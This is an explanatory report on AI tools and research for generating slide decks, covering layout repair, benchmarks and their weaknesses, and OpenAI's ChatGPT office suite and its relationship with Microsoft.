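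### Choosing a layout

Text and layout limit each other. Three narrow columns suit three short points but make one long explanation hard to read. The software can settle the wording first and then look for a layout that holds it, or pick an attractive layout and write text to fit.

*Beyond Code and Pixels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SlidesWeaver, a system that can either settle the text first or start from the layout. When it settled the text first, 95% of slides on average had no serious overlap, no clipped objects and nothing outside the slide's edges, compared with 72% when it started from the layout. Starting from the layout was faster, at about 9 minutes per deck instead of 21, and somewhat cheaper. Settling the text first makes more sense for a company whose lawyers have already approved the wording.

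### What a PPTX file contains

The software then has to write everything into a file. PowerPoint's format, PPTX, is a compressed folder, and anyone can look inside by changing the file's extension to .zip. It holds one text file for each slide, plus files for the layouts, the theme's colours and fonts, and the pictures. The text files use XML, a notation that labels every piece of data.

The file for a slide lists its objects with their positions and sizes. PowerPoint measures length in units of 1/914,400 of an inch, so a text box 4 inches wide has a width of 3,657,600. An editable chart has its own file and usually a small spreadsheet with the data. If a user changes a number in that spreadsheet, the chart on the slide changes too.

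XML is wordy, and Zheng and colleagues found that it is hard for language models to edit reliably. Their system, PPTAgent, gives the model a simpler version of each slide in HTML, the language of web pages, and a few commands for changes such as replacing text or deleting an image. Without the HTML version, PPTAgent completed about 75% of decks instead of 95%. Other systems have the model write a short program with python-pptx, a code library that produces the XML.

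A PPTX file records the size of a text box and the words in it, but not where each line ends. PowerPoint calculates the line breaks when it displays the slide, so a program that only writes the file cannot guarantee that the text will fit.

### A headline that does not fit

Suppose the outline contains the headline "Customer renewals rose in every region in the second quarter", which has 60 characters, counting spaces. The layout sets it in 24-point type in a box 4 inches wide and 1 inch high. An inch is 72 points, so the box measures 288 by 72 points.

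At this size a character is about 12 points wide on average, so each line holds 288 ÷ 12 = 24 characters. The headline needs 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5 lines, which rounds up to three. With a line spacing of 1.2, each line is 24 × 1.2 = 28.8 points high, so three lines take up 86.4 points. The text is 14.4 points too tall for the box, and the last line may overlap whatever is below it.

A rendering check finds the fault by drawing the slide in a web browser or LibreOffice, a free office suite, which sets the text in a real font and shows where the lines break. The checking program then compares the height of the text with that of the box and reports to the model that the headline overflows by about 14 points. It can also send the picture to a vision model, an AI model that can interpret images, to check for overlaps.

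The model has several possible repairs:

- **Shorten the text.** "Renewals rose in every region in Q2" has 35 characters and fits on two lines, which need 57.6 points.
- **Reduce the type size.** At 18 points, about 32 characters fit on a line, and the full headline needs two lines and 43.2 points. But it will then look smaller than the headlines on other slides.
- **Widen the box.** At 5.5 inches, 33 characters fit on a line, and two lines are enough. This works only if the space beside the box is free.

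Shortening the headline is usually the best fix, because its size and position stay as the template set them. If the exact wording matters, widening the text box is safer.

The example also shows why counting characters is not enough. A box 5 inches wide holds 30 characters per line, so by character count the 60-character headline would fit on two lines. But lines break between words, so the headline would take three lines ("Customer renewals rose in", "every region in the second" and "quarter") and still overflow. Even a rendering check can be wrong if the computer lacks the company's font and substitutes one with narrower letters.

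### Inspecting and repairing the slides

Many systems revise a whole slide or deck before checking the result. By then it may have several faults, and it is hard to tell which change caused each one. In *ReDeck* (2026), Tian, Zeng and colleagues from Microsoft and three Chinese universities had their agent make one small edit at a time and rendered the slide after each edit. The agent then received a short report with the positions of the main objects and any new overflow or overlap. The researchers left out screenshots at this stage because agents often hallucinated when they got one after every step.

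The agent may make a slide temporarily worse, for example by enlarging the text before it moves the box. But at the end of a round, the system rejects the deck if it has more layout faults than at the start. This does not guarantee clean slides, since a deck that began with ten faults could pass with ten.

In tests on 100 research papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ReDeck raised the rate of clean layouts from 64.1% to 91.5%. When the agent received feedback less often, in a report after every eighth edit, the rate reached only 82.1%. A version that edited PPTX files directly, rather than web pages, raised the rate from 58% to 82%.

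More checking did not always help. ReDeck has a library of 237 checks for problems such as wrong font sizes, missing content and unsupported claims, and it normally runs three to five of them in each round. When the researchers ran all 237 every time, 62.8% of layouts were clean, slightly fewer than with no repair at all. The checks kept flagging new style issues, and the agent broke the layout while trying to fix them.

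SlideLab checks both layout and content. A vision model looks at an image of each slide and can correct the layout up to three times. Then another model checks the deck against the original paper for wrong numbers and unsupported claims, which a layout check would miss.

### Template, code or image?

AI can produce the slides by filling in a template, by writing code, or by generating each slide as a picture.

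| Method | Looks | House style | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a template | As good as the template, but can be repetitive | Closest match, because the slides come from the company | Easy |
| Writing code | Flexible, but often plain and regular | Good if the code uses the company's own layouts | Easy in PPTX; web pages need conversion |
| Generating images | Richest illustrations and most varied designs | Approximate; fonts, colours and logos can drift | Hard, because text and charts are part of the picture |

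PPTAgent is close to the template method. It sorts the slides of an existing deck into groups by purpose, such as opening slides and bullet-point slides. For each new slide, it chooses one of these as a model and replaces its content. Companies with strict rules about fonts and logos will probably prefer this method. OpenAI's Template Creator is similar and can save the slide order and visual style of a finished deck for reuse. But a template may have no suitable slide for unusual material, and the software then has to fit the content into an unsuitable one.

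Writing code gives the model more freedom, because it can place any object anywhere. The model can write a program that creates a PPTX file, or a web page that other software converts later. The advantage of a web page is that a browser can measure every object exactly. Zhou and colleagues observed that code-writing models still return to a few regular arrangements, such as rows of boxes. They attribute this to the model having to choose coordinates before it can see whether the slide looks balanced.

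An image model works directly on the picture and tends to produce livelier slides, but the slides are flat images. Software can try to convert them into editable files. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026) compares systems that do this, including one in which a vision model writes a program to redraw the slide from the picture. Zhou and colleagues warn that such reconstructions can miss text, duplicate it or break it into fragments. To rebuild a bar chart, the software also has to estimate the numbers from the height of the bars.

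SlidesWeaver combines code and images. An image model sketches a composition and later draws the illustrations, while headlines and other text remain ordinary text boxes. When the sketches were removed, a measure of layout variety within a deck fell from 0.84 to 0.54, while the share of clean slides hardly changed. This is good evidence that image models can make editable slides less monotonous. The illustrations are pictures, so a user can move or replace them but cannot easily correct a detail inside one.

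### The first benchmarks

Research on this subject has moved quickly since January 2025, when *AutoPresent* and *PPTAgent* appeared. *AutoPresent* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 310 decks and provided instructions for recreating their slides, with 585 examples for testing. Models had to make one slide at a time. The paper measured how closely each result matched the original and used GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to rate the design.

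Small models often failed to write a program that ran. Llama, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 2.1% of cases. Ge and colleagues then wrote a library of simple commands, such as one for adding a title, which cut the average program from 170 lines to 13, and Llama's success rate rose to 54.4%. On instructions that described the images without supplying them, GPT-4o scored 56.3 out of 100 with the library, while the image generator DALL-E 3 scored 50.2. DALL-E 3's slides often contained meaningless words.

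GPT-4o could also improve its slides slightly by looking at them and revising the code. One round raised its score from 58.0 to 59.5 when it had the images, and further rounds added little. People who rated a sample of the slides still preferred those made by humans.

PPTAgent produced whole decks. Zheng and colleagues gave it 50 documents and 50 existing decks as examples, and had GPT-4o rate the results for content, design and coherence. Later researchers have often used this scoring method, called PPTEval. The best version of PPTAgent averaged 3.67 out of 5, while two older methods scored about 3. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the AI models and the methods have improved a great deal.

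### What the tests of 2026 found

PresentBench is much stricter than PPTEval. For each task, Chen and colleagues wrote about 54 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a required section is present and whether its figures match the source. The benchmark also checks every slide for claims the source does not support. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions one at a time. The table gives some scores, out of 100, for products available in early 2026.

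| Product | Overall | Design and layout | Correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM (Google) | 62.5 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 45.1 |
| Manus 1.6 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| PPTAgent v2 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 28.8 |
| Gamma | 49.2 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 35.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 | 44.6 |

Correctness is the share of required points that the deck contains and gets right. Fidelity is the share of slides with no unsupported or contradictory details. A product can therefore score fairly well on fidelity by including less, which may explain how Qwen came close to NotebookLM on fidelity despite covering far less of the required content.

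Even NotebookLM had an unsupported or contradictory detail on more than half of its slides, according to the AI judge. It scored lower on economic and financial reports (58.2) than on academic papers (68.6), and the reports are closer to everyday office work. Newer models would probably score higher. Google makes both the judge and the winner, which may affect the ranking. The test also gives no marks for editability, so a deck of flat pictures could come first.

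Vats and colleagues showed 15 volunteers, some of whom had written papers in the test, four decks for each of 30 research papers and asked which they would use at a conference. SlideLab won for 23 papers and Kimi Slides, a Chinese commercial product, for the other seven. Manus and DeepPresenter, an open-source system, won none. The volunteers complained about too much text in Manus's decks, overcrowded slides from Kimi, and factual errors and empty space in DeepPresenter's. A weakness of the study is that the volunteers personally knew the researchers who ran it, although they did not know which system had made each deck.

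Three people compared ReDeck's decks with DeepPresenter's on 45 tasks. The majority preferred ReDeck's deck on 33 tasks and judged it more faithful to the source on 31.

SlidesWeaver is the newest of these systems. Zhou and colleagues ran it and three others on 72 requests with several combinations of language and image models, and an OpenAI model judged the results. SlidesWeaver scored best on every measure of quality with each language model. Its decks scored higher for following instructions than for looking good. With GPT-5.4, the version that fixes the text first scored 4.92 out of 5 for following instructions and 3.29 for visual expressiveness.

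The way a system organizes the work can matter more than the language model. When both systems used Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and the same image model, 60% of DeepPresenter's slides had a clean layout, compared with 97% of SlidesWeaver's. SlideLab won its human comparison using MiMo-V2.5-Pro for most of the writing, while DeepPresenter used GPT-5.5 throughout. Small teams such as NextSlide's can therefore improve their slides without training a better model.

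It is hard to say which language model makes the best slides now. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhou and colleagues tested in November 2026, are well behind the latest models from OpenAI and Google. Model ML, a company that makes AI for financial firms, tested GPT-6 Astra in September and gave it the top score in four of five categories of work. It found that the model's presentations looked better and more complete than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said its slides follow users' templates more closely, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Both companies have products to sell, and neither claim shows how these models compare with their rivals on slides alone.

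Most of these systems build slides from code. An agent can also click and type in PowerPoint as a person would, which gives it access to animations and every other function. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which is unrelated to PPTEval, tested this ability and found that agents often made only partial progress on a task. Errors are more serious when an agent edits a deck that someone has already worked on. *EditPPT* (2026) recommends that editing software keep the original file, log every change, and ask before overwriting anything.

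### A false number on a handsome slide

Researchers usually score decks automatically because human grading is slow and expensive. A program can check simple rules, a language model can read the text, and a vision model can look at the slides. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses all three. Its content judges read text taken from the finished PPTX file, so an agent cannot earn marks by describing slides it never made. The formatting check is weaker because it relies on the agent's description of the deck.

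Vats and colleagues tested the judges by damaging 15 good decks on purpose. When they shuffled the slides, all the scoring methods noticed. PPTEval's score for coherence, for instance, fell from 4.90 to 3.70. When they put one false number into each deck, the scores hardly moved:

| Scoring method | Before | After the false number |
|---|---|---|
| PPTEval, content (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| SlidesGen-Bench, quiz accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
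| PresentBench, checks against the source (%) | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| ConfArena, faithfulness (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.57 |

PresentBench's score even rose. ConfArena is the researchers' own method, in which one model checks each slide against the paper while others play audience members and ask questions. The researchers count both ConfArena and PPTEval as detecting the error because their scores moved in the right direction. But with only 15 decks, a change of 0.01 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance. ConfArena's count of factual errors is clearer evidence, because it rose by 1.51 on average.

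Despite these results, a model can often find a wrong number when it compares one figure with its source. But an overall score combines hundreds of details, so a single error barely affects it, even though that error may matter more to the presenter than everything else on the slide.

Human judges miss errors too. Chen and colleagues asked people to rank five decks for each of 24 tasks. The raters typically took about three minutes, which is too little time to check facts against 34 pages of source material. PresentBench's rankings agreed better with the raters' rankings when the researchers left out its fidelity checks, which suggests that the raters judged mainly by appearance and structure. Other human checks are very small. In *SeaSlides* (2026), one graduate student rated all 160 decks.

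AI judges have biases. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested how well they compare charts. About 35% of the mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came from position bias, a tendency to favour a chart because of where it appears in the comparison. Repeating the comparison with the order swapped is an easy way to detect this bias.

The number of errors in AI-made decks is therefore uncertain, but not small. ConfArena found 0.71 factual problems per slide in SlideLab's decks (about 14 per deck) and 2.08 in DeepPresenter's (about 38 per deck). These include unsupported statements as well as wrong numbers, so some may be harmless. The choice of judge also matters. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge with a Google model and used a smaller set of papers, SlideLab's figure was 1.24 per slide, slightly worse than Kimi's.

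### How AI compares with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Some tasks involve making a spreadsheet or slide deck from reference files, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Experts compare the AI's file with a professional's without knowing which is which.

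Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at the launch in September 2025, when the experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, GPT-5.2 had the best result at 70.9%, a score that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. The top model scored roughly 74% in the researchers' updated results. If AI and professionals were equally good and there were no ties, the figure would be 50%.

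These scores cover all kinds of work, so they do not show how often the experts preferred an AI-made deck. Slides may have raised the models' scores. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that neat formatting and strong visuals can earn higher scores even when the content is no better, and that AI did much worse against professionals on plain text.

More recent tests have mixed results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest rival from Anthropic, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. This does not necessarily contradict GDPval, because an expert may prefer one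 of two files and still want to correct it before sending it to a client.

### Time and cost

AI could save many hours of work on slides. In figures cited by *PPT-Eval*, the presentation design agency Buffalo 7 reports that 28.7% of business leaders spend at least five hours a week making them. Buffalo 7 sells slide design, so it has an interest in high numbers, but few office workers would doubt that decks take a lot of time.

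It is less clear how much of that time AI saves. Axios reported that models completed GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. The saving in a real office must be smaller, because somebody has to explain the task, check the result and fix it. None of the slide benchmarks described here timed people making the same deck with and without AI. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, and it should measure both the time spent on corrections and the errors that remain.

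The computing is cheap. SlideLab takes about 12 minutes and costs $0.58 per deck, while ReDeck takes about an hour and costs $1.74. Cost estimates for the same system vary with the models and settings. DeepPresenter cost about $0.12 per deck in ReDeck's tests, $1.02 in SlidesWeaver's and $2.10 in SlideLab's. Even $2.10 pays for only a few minutes of an office worker's time, so the saving depends mostly on how long a person needs to check and correct the deck.

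## What office suite has OpenAI built inside ChatGPT?

By December 2026, the suite consisted of Pages for documents and ChatGPT Slides for presentations, both inside Space. OpenAI had also promised a spreadsheet editor, Sheets, which had probably not come out yet. That year, OpenAI also brought ChatGPT into Microsoft's Excel, PowerPoint and Word.

### From a reported plan to a product

In June 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had designed tools for editing documents together and messaging colleagues inside ChatGPT. These tools would compete with Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. The first related features to reach users were more modest. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could make slides and spreadsheets for people to open in other programs. OpenAI called the slide feature a beta and warned that its slides could look rudimentary.

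Most of the suite followed in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Where people edit the file |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | ChatGPT for Excel | Excel |
| May 21 | ChatGPT for PowerPoint (general release on July 6) | PowerPoint |
| July 9 | ChatGPT Work | Any program that opens the finished file |
| September 17 | ChatGPT for Word | Word |
| September 29 | Space and Pages | ChatGPT |
| October 16 | ChatGPT Slides | ChatGPT |
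| November 20 | Space, Pages and Slides for Plus subscribers | ChatGPT |

OpenAI was evidently developing the add-in and its own editors at the same time, since the Word version came out only 12 days before Pages.

Space grew out of Library, the part of ChatGPT that stored users' files. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT gained a full-screen editor for long texts in June, and users could save them to Library. In August and September, OpenAI connected Library to Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, and let users share files and folders. When Space opened, it replaced Library for everyone who had access.

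### ChatGPT inside Excel, PowerPoint and Word

A single add-in now covers all three programs. In Word, the user can use the ChatGPT sidebar to draft text from notes, summarize a document, revise a selected passage, or adjust headings and formatting. In PowerPoint, ChatGPT can also answer questions about a deck, such as what its story is or what the audience is likely to ask. For larger edits, OpenAI recommends asking for a plan first, so the user knows which slides ChatGPT would change.

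OpenAI says the PowerPoint version has two limits. New or edited slides may not match the preferred template perfectly, and some advanced work with charts, shapes, formatting and slide management may be limited or still in development. The second limit is minor because users are already in PowerPoint and can make the changes by hand. Template mismatches are a bigger problem because companies with a strict house style are among the most likely to want AI inside PowerPoint, and someone there will have to correct the fonts and spacing.

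Companies can reduce this work with skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of presentation. A skill can contain style rules and the expected order of sections, so employees don't have to explain them in every request.

OpenAI's tools are more closely integrated with Excel than with PowerPoint. With the add-in installed, Codex can inspect and change a workbook open on the user's computer. The corresponding feature for ChatGPT Work did not support PowerPoint at launch. The agent can still produce a PowerPoint file, but a user who wants help with an open deck normally has to ask in the sidebar.

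### ChatGPT Work as the link

ChatGPT Work is separate from the add-in and the new editors, and it lets users choose where the files it makes go. It can create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and with the right connection it can also write directly to Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. Since October, users have also been able to ask it for a presentation in Space, which opens in ChatGPT Slides.

The user can correct a finished file by pointing at the problem. In the desktop app, the user can open the deck beside the conversation, then select a claim and ask for its source, or mark a slide that needs a different layout. Selecting a chart is often easier than describing it, and it avoids the mistakes that a description like "the second chart on slide 7" can cause.

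OpenAI offers templates for recurring work, such as a team's weekly report. A template combines a reference file, which would otherwise serve as an example for only one request, with instructions and a description of the expected result, so the team can reuse all three. Templates made on the web do not sync with those saved by Codex on a computer. A template is also personal at first. To share it across a company, its author has to package it as a plugin, an extension for ChatGPT, and ask an administrator to publish it. On a desktop computer, the author can also send it to colleagues as a ZIP file.

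In its launch post, OpenAI reported that the agent, ChatGPT Work, had cut month-end closing and forecasting for OpenAI's finance team from days to hours by finding the data, reconciling it, making slides and verifying the results. This use is plausible because the steps are similar every month and the numbers can be compared with the accounts. But OpenAI chose the example and published no error rates or timings, and its finance staff can get help from the people who built the tool.

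### How Space, Pages and ChatGPT Slides work

In Space, a user creates a separate space for each project, adds Pages, decks and other files, and invites people. OpenAI's Meetings plugin, at first available only on Macs, listens to a meeting, saves a summary with action items in Space, and deletes the audio once the notes are ready.

ChatGPT already had a feature called Projects, and existing projects remain separate from Space. A team may have older material in a project and newer documents in a space, which is a little confusing in a product meant to bring work together.

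A Page can begin as a conversation, a template or a blank document. It can hold text, tables, images, charts, files and interactive content, such as a dashboard where readers can explore the figures. Users can type into the Page or ask ChatGPT to revise it. Keverenge reported that Codex can also help with Pages.

In ChatGPT Slides, users can start from a conversation, files, an outline, a built-in template or an example deck that guides the style. According to *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* (杨, 2026), ChatGPT asks questions to clarify the request, then drafts the slides in front of the user, who can give feedback while it works. Users can edit the text, shapes, charts and images directly.

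Several people can edit the same Page or deck at once, as in Google Workspace, but each collaborator on a Page also has their own ChatGPT, with their own chats and memory, and all of these assistants can work on the same document. Users can also call on a dot, an agent that has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. For example, a colleague might mention a dot in a comment asking for newer figures, and the dot would look for them and update the Page.

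Holt (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* that ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams, two popular office messaging programs. Users on Business and Enterprise plans can mention ChatGPT in a discussion there and ask it to turn the discussion into a project brief. Colleagues without a ChatGPT licence can add information in the same thread, according to 杨.

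### One deck from request to export

Suppose the manager of a small hotel chain has to present guest survey results to the owners. She opens ChatGPT Work, attaches the results and last year's presentation, and asks for an eight-slide deck in Space that uses the old presentation's style but none of its content.

ChatGPT asks what decision the owners have to make, and she answers that they must choose which of three hotels to renovate first. A comparison of the hotels now belongs near the beginning of the deck, and general praise for the breakfast can go at the end. As the slides appear one after another, she interrupts to say that the owners already know the hotels and don't need an introduction to each.

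She then checks the draft against the survey. One chart gives a hotel's cleanliness score as 7.8 instead of 7.3, so she corrects the chart herself. A headline calls the hotel's guests "furious", which the survey doesn't support, so she asks ChatGPT for a more sober one.

Next, she invites two colleagues. The finance director rewrites the slide on costs while the head of housekeeping comments on another. A third slide has too much text, and one of them marks it for ChatGPT to shorten.

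When the deck is ready, the manager can present it directly from ChatGPT. In the web version, she can also export it to PowerPoint, Google Slides or PDF. The desktop app can open the deck in PowerPoint or Apple's Keynote if that program is installed.

OpenAI promises that decks exported to PowerPoint or Google Slides keep their formatting and stay editable. A missing font can still change where the lines break, so the manager should check the exported file before the meeting. The PowerPoint file is also a separate copy, so if the finance director corrects a cost in Space the next morning, the owners' copy will not change.

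### Files that update themselves

A Page can also pull current information from other programs. 杨's examples are a to-do list that updates with a team's latest work and a product tracker that updates from a connected data source.

Scheduled tasks can update presentations automatically, either at set times or when something happens in a connected app. One of OpenAI's examples is a task that updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. In August 2026, events that could start a task included a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel, and a proposed change to code on GitHub, where many programmers store their work. OpenAI added events from other supported plugins at the end of September.

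Teams on Business and Enterprise plans can share a task and edit its instructions together. On personal plans, the recipient gets an independent copy, so if one person improves the instructions for a weekly report, the other person's report doesn't change.

Automatic updates suit material that changes often and has a simple structure, such as a list of open tasks. They are riskier for a deck that contains an argument. The agent may add a wrong figure after someone has checked every slide, and a new figure can contradict a previously correct headline. OpenAI lets users decide when the agent needs their approval, and requiring approval would be sensible for anything that goes to a client.

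### Sharing and privacy

Sharing a Page does not give other people access to the author's private chats or to ChatGPT's memory of the author, but they can see everything on the Page. ChatGPT can use connected email and files when it writes, so a shared Page could contain private information that nobody typed there. The author should therefore check a Page for confidential details as well as mistakes before inviting anyone.

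When OpenAI introduced sharing in Library, it let owners give each person viewer or editor access. It also made the owner of a shared folder the owner of every file others put into it. If the owner removes a colleague from the folder, the colleague loses access even to their own uploads. Space replaced Library three weeks later, and it is worth checking whether the same rule applies there before using it with freelancers or another company.

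A company's settings limit what its employees can share. Sharing in Space is an opt-in preview for Enterprise customers. Administrators can also decide which apps ChatGPT may connect to and what it may do there. A feature called auto-review uses a second AI model to check important actions in connected tools before they happen, to catch unauthorized sharing.

Microsoft's terms also apply to files edited with the add-in, whereas a deck made in ChatGPT Slides involves only OpenAI until someone exports it. Dealing with one company is simpler, but many businesses have already approved Microsoft to store confidential documents and would have to approve OpenAI separately.

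The plan also affects whether OpenAI may train its models on a user's material. OpenAI has long promised business customers that it does not train on their data by default. People with personal accounts usually have to turn training off in the settings. An employee who uploads a client's documents to a personal Plus account may therefore give OpenAI permission that the employer would not have granted.

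### Plans and usage limits

At first, Space was available only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. On November 20, OpenAI began extending it to subscribers aged 18 and over on the $20-a-month Plus plan (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Space Rolls Out to Plus Users Worldwide*). Plus subscribers get both Pages and ChatGPT Slides. The rollout is gradual, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026).

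| Feature | Free and Go | Plus ($20 a month) | Pro ($100 to $500 a month) | Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint and Word add-in | Yes, with limited use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Work | Desktop app only, at launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Space, Pages and Slides | No | Since November 20 | Since their launch | Since their launch |
| Tasks shared by a team | No | No | No | Yes |

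People without a subscription can therefore use ChatGPT in PowerPoint but not in OpenAI's own presentation editor. This makes the add-in the easier way to try AI on slides and keeps OpenAI's free users working in Microsoft's program.

OpenAI meters use in credits rather than selling a fixed number of decks. A typical request in PowerPoint with GPT-5.5 uses 10 to 50 credits, so a user who sends ten messages while improving a deck would use 100 to 500.

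The add-in and ChatGPT Work share an allowance with Codex on the plans that include it, so a programmer who has used Codex heavily may have little left for a presentation at the end of the week. OpenAI changes the allowances fairly often. On October 29, it doubled the Work and Codex allowance in its $100 and $500 Pro plans and cancelled a reduction it had announced a month earlier for the $200 plan. Such changes make it hard for a small company to predict what its slides will cost.

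### What an early reviewer found

In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) tested Space for the technology publication Every and used Space to write the review. He found it an easy replacement for Proof, the document editor he had used before. The most obvious advantage was that he no longer had to switch between ChatGPT and a separate writing program.

Speed was a less obvious advantage. To edit a file in Google Docs, a dot has to operate the program through a browser, and Shipper found that its changes appeared very slowly. OpenAI's own documents had no such delay. This is a good reason to build new editors, because an add-in or a browser agent has to work through controls that another company designed for people, while OpenAI can give its agents direct access to everything in a Page.

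Shipper found the dots themselves less convincing. He had trouble with permissions, some messages were lost, and his dot often failed to connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. The dot sometimes failed to identify which computer or conversation it should be working in, and Shipper wasn't sure either. He still used it more and more, but advised most readers to wait a week or two for fixes. He also worried that adding so many new features at once could make OpenAI's software lose the simplicity he had liked in Codex.

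Shipper's review covers only the first days and appeared on September 29, more than two weeks before ChatGPT Slides began to reach users. It is therefore useful evidence about writing in Space but little evidence about making presentations there. In a good test of ChatGPT Slides, several people would edit a long deck together, export it to PowerPoint and count the errors.

### What is still missing

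The largest gap in the suite is the spreadsheet editor, Sheets. OpenAI announced it with Pages and Slides but said Sheets would come later. OpenAI's release notes had not listed it by October 30, and reports on the Plus rollout in late November mention pages and slides but not Sheets. Only Pages was available on the day of the announcement, when Shipper described native apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides.

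ChatGPT Work can create an Excel file or a Google Sheet, the add-in works inside Excel, and Space can store the results, but users have to leave ChatGPT to edit cells by hand. This is a serious limitation for finance teams, whose decks usually begin as tables. In Microsoft's or Google's suite, a chart on a slide can stay linked to its source spreadsheet, and an update to one can pass to the other.

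ChatGPT Slides also appears to have fewer functions than PowerPoint. OpenAI's release note covers text, images, shapes, charts, comments, presenting and export, but not animations, speaker notes or version history. Release notes are short, so some of the omitted features may exist, but people who depend on them may want to check before moving a presentation.

It is also unclear how well the suite handles existing files. Many companies have thousands of decks, and much office work consists of changing last month's version. OpenAI presents an existing deck mainly as a guide to style and layout for a new one. A user who wants to change three slides in a complicated PowerPoint file without altering the rest is probably better off with the add-in, which edits the original.

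Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace also include email and calendars. OpenAI has no email service, so it connects ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook and iCloud. These connections are enough for an agent to draft messages or find a free hour, but a company would still have to pay another provider for its mailboxes. That provider is usually Microsoft or Google, so the subscription often already includes a word processor, a spreadsheet and a presentation program.

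Space launched on the web and in the desktop app, with a mobile version to follow. The lack of a phone version hardly matters for making slides, but it is more of a nuisance for reading a colleague's Page on the train.

A less visible difference is how long the features last. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI withdrew or announced the end of several parts of ChatGPT:

- canvas, an earlier tool for writing and coding
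- Pulse, which prepared daily updates
- group chats, in which several people talked with ChatGPT together
- Atlas, a web browser, whose users had one month to save their bookmarks and open tabs
- custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users had set up for particular jobs

OpenAI replaced most of these with something similar and often better. But people expect to be able to open an office document years later. ChatGPT Slides users can export to PowerPoint, which protects them fairly well. Pages are less protected, because an interactive dashboard has no real equivalent in a Word file.

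### Did NextSlide's team build ChatGPT Slides?

This is consistent with the dates, since Beshry probably joined OpenAI about seven months before ChatGPT Slides began to reach users. NextSlide and ChatGPT Slides also do much the same job, and it would be odd for OpenAI to hire people with that experience and assign them to unrelated work.

That evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI credited nobody in its release note for ChatGPT Slides, and Beshry has said only that his team works on ChatGPT. The team could also have used its NextSlide experience on other projects. In 2026, OpenAI was developing the PowerPoint add-in and ChatGPT Work's slide-making abilities, and it was training its models to follow templates more closely.

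The NextSlide team is unlikely to have built the whole editor. OpenAI had been working on slides since at least July 2025, when NextSlide was only about three months old. ChatGPT Slides also needs software that lets several people edit a file at once, controls who can open it, and exports it to other formats. Nothing in Beshry's public description of NextSlide suggests that it specialized in shared editing. If the team did work on ChatGPT Slides, its most natural contribution would have been to the first draft that appears after a user's request.

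## How can OpenAI compete with Microsoft, its partner and investor?

OpenAI is free to compete with Microsoft because Microsoft has a large minority stake in the company but doesn't control it. The contract terms the two companies have published don't bar OpenAI from office software. Microsoft also earns money when customers pay for ChatGPT, though probably less than if they bought Copilot instead.

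### Is Microsoft OpenAI's biggest investor?

The Next Web calls Microsoft OpenAI's "largest investor" in its article on NextSlide. That is still true by shares, but it has not been true by cash invested since 2025.

Microsoft's stake dates from October 28, 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The change gave Microsoft 27% of the company, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, received 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Microsoft therefore cannot order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT Slides, even though it owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does.

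The companies valued Microsoft's stake of about 27% at about $135 billion, which put the value of all of OpenAI at about $500 billion ($135 billion ÷ 0.27). Some reports confuse the two numbers. The headline of 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026) gives $135 billion as the valuation without making clear that this is the value of the stake.

Reports in 2026 still put Microsoft's share of OpenAI at 27%, but the true figure may be lower. Early that year, OpenAI raised about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. New shares worth 14% of the company would reduce a 27% stake to about 23%, unless Microsoft bought many of them. It probably didn't, because the total it had paid into OpenAI barely rose. Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by September 2025, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss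 last quarter*. The total in its next annual report was $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% in October 2025, perhaps 23% now | $11.9 billion paid |
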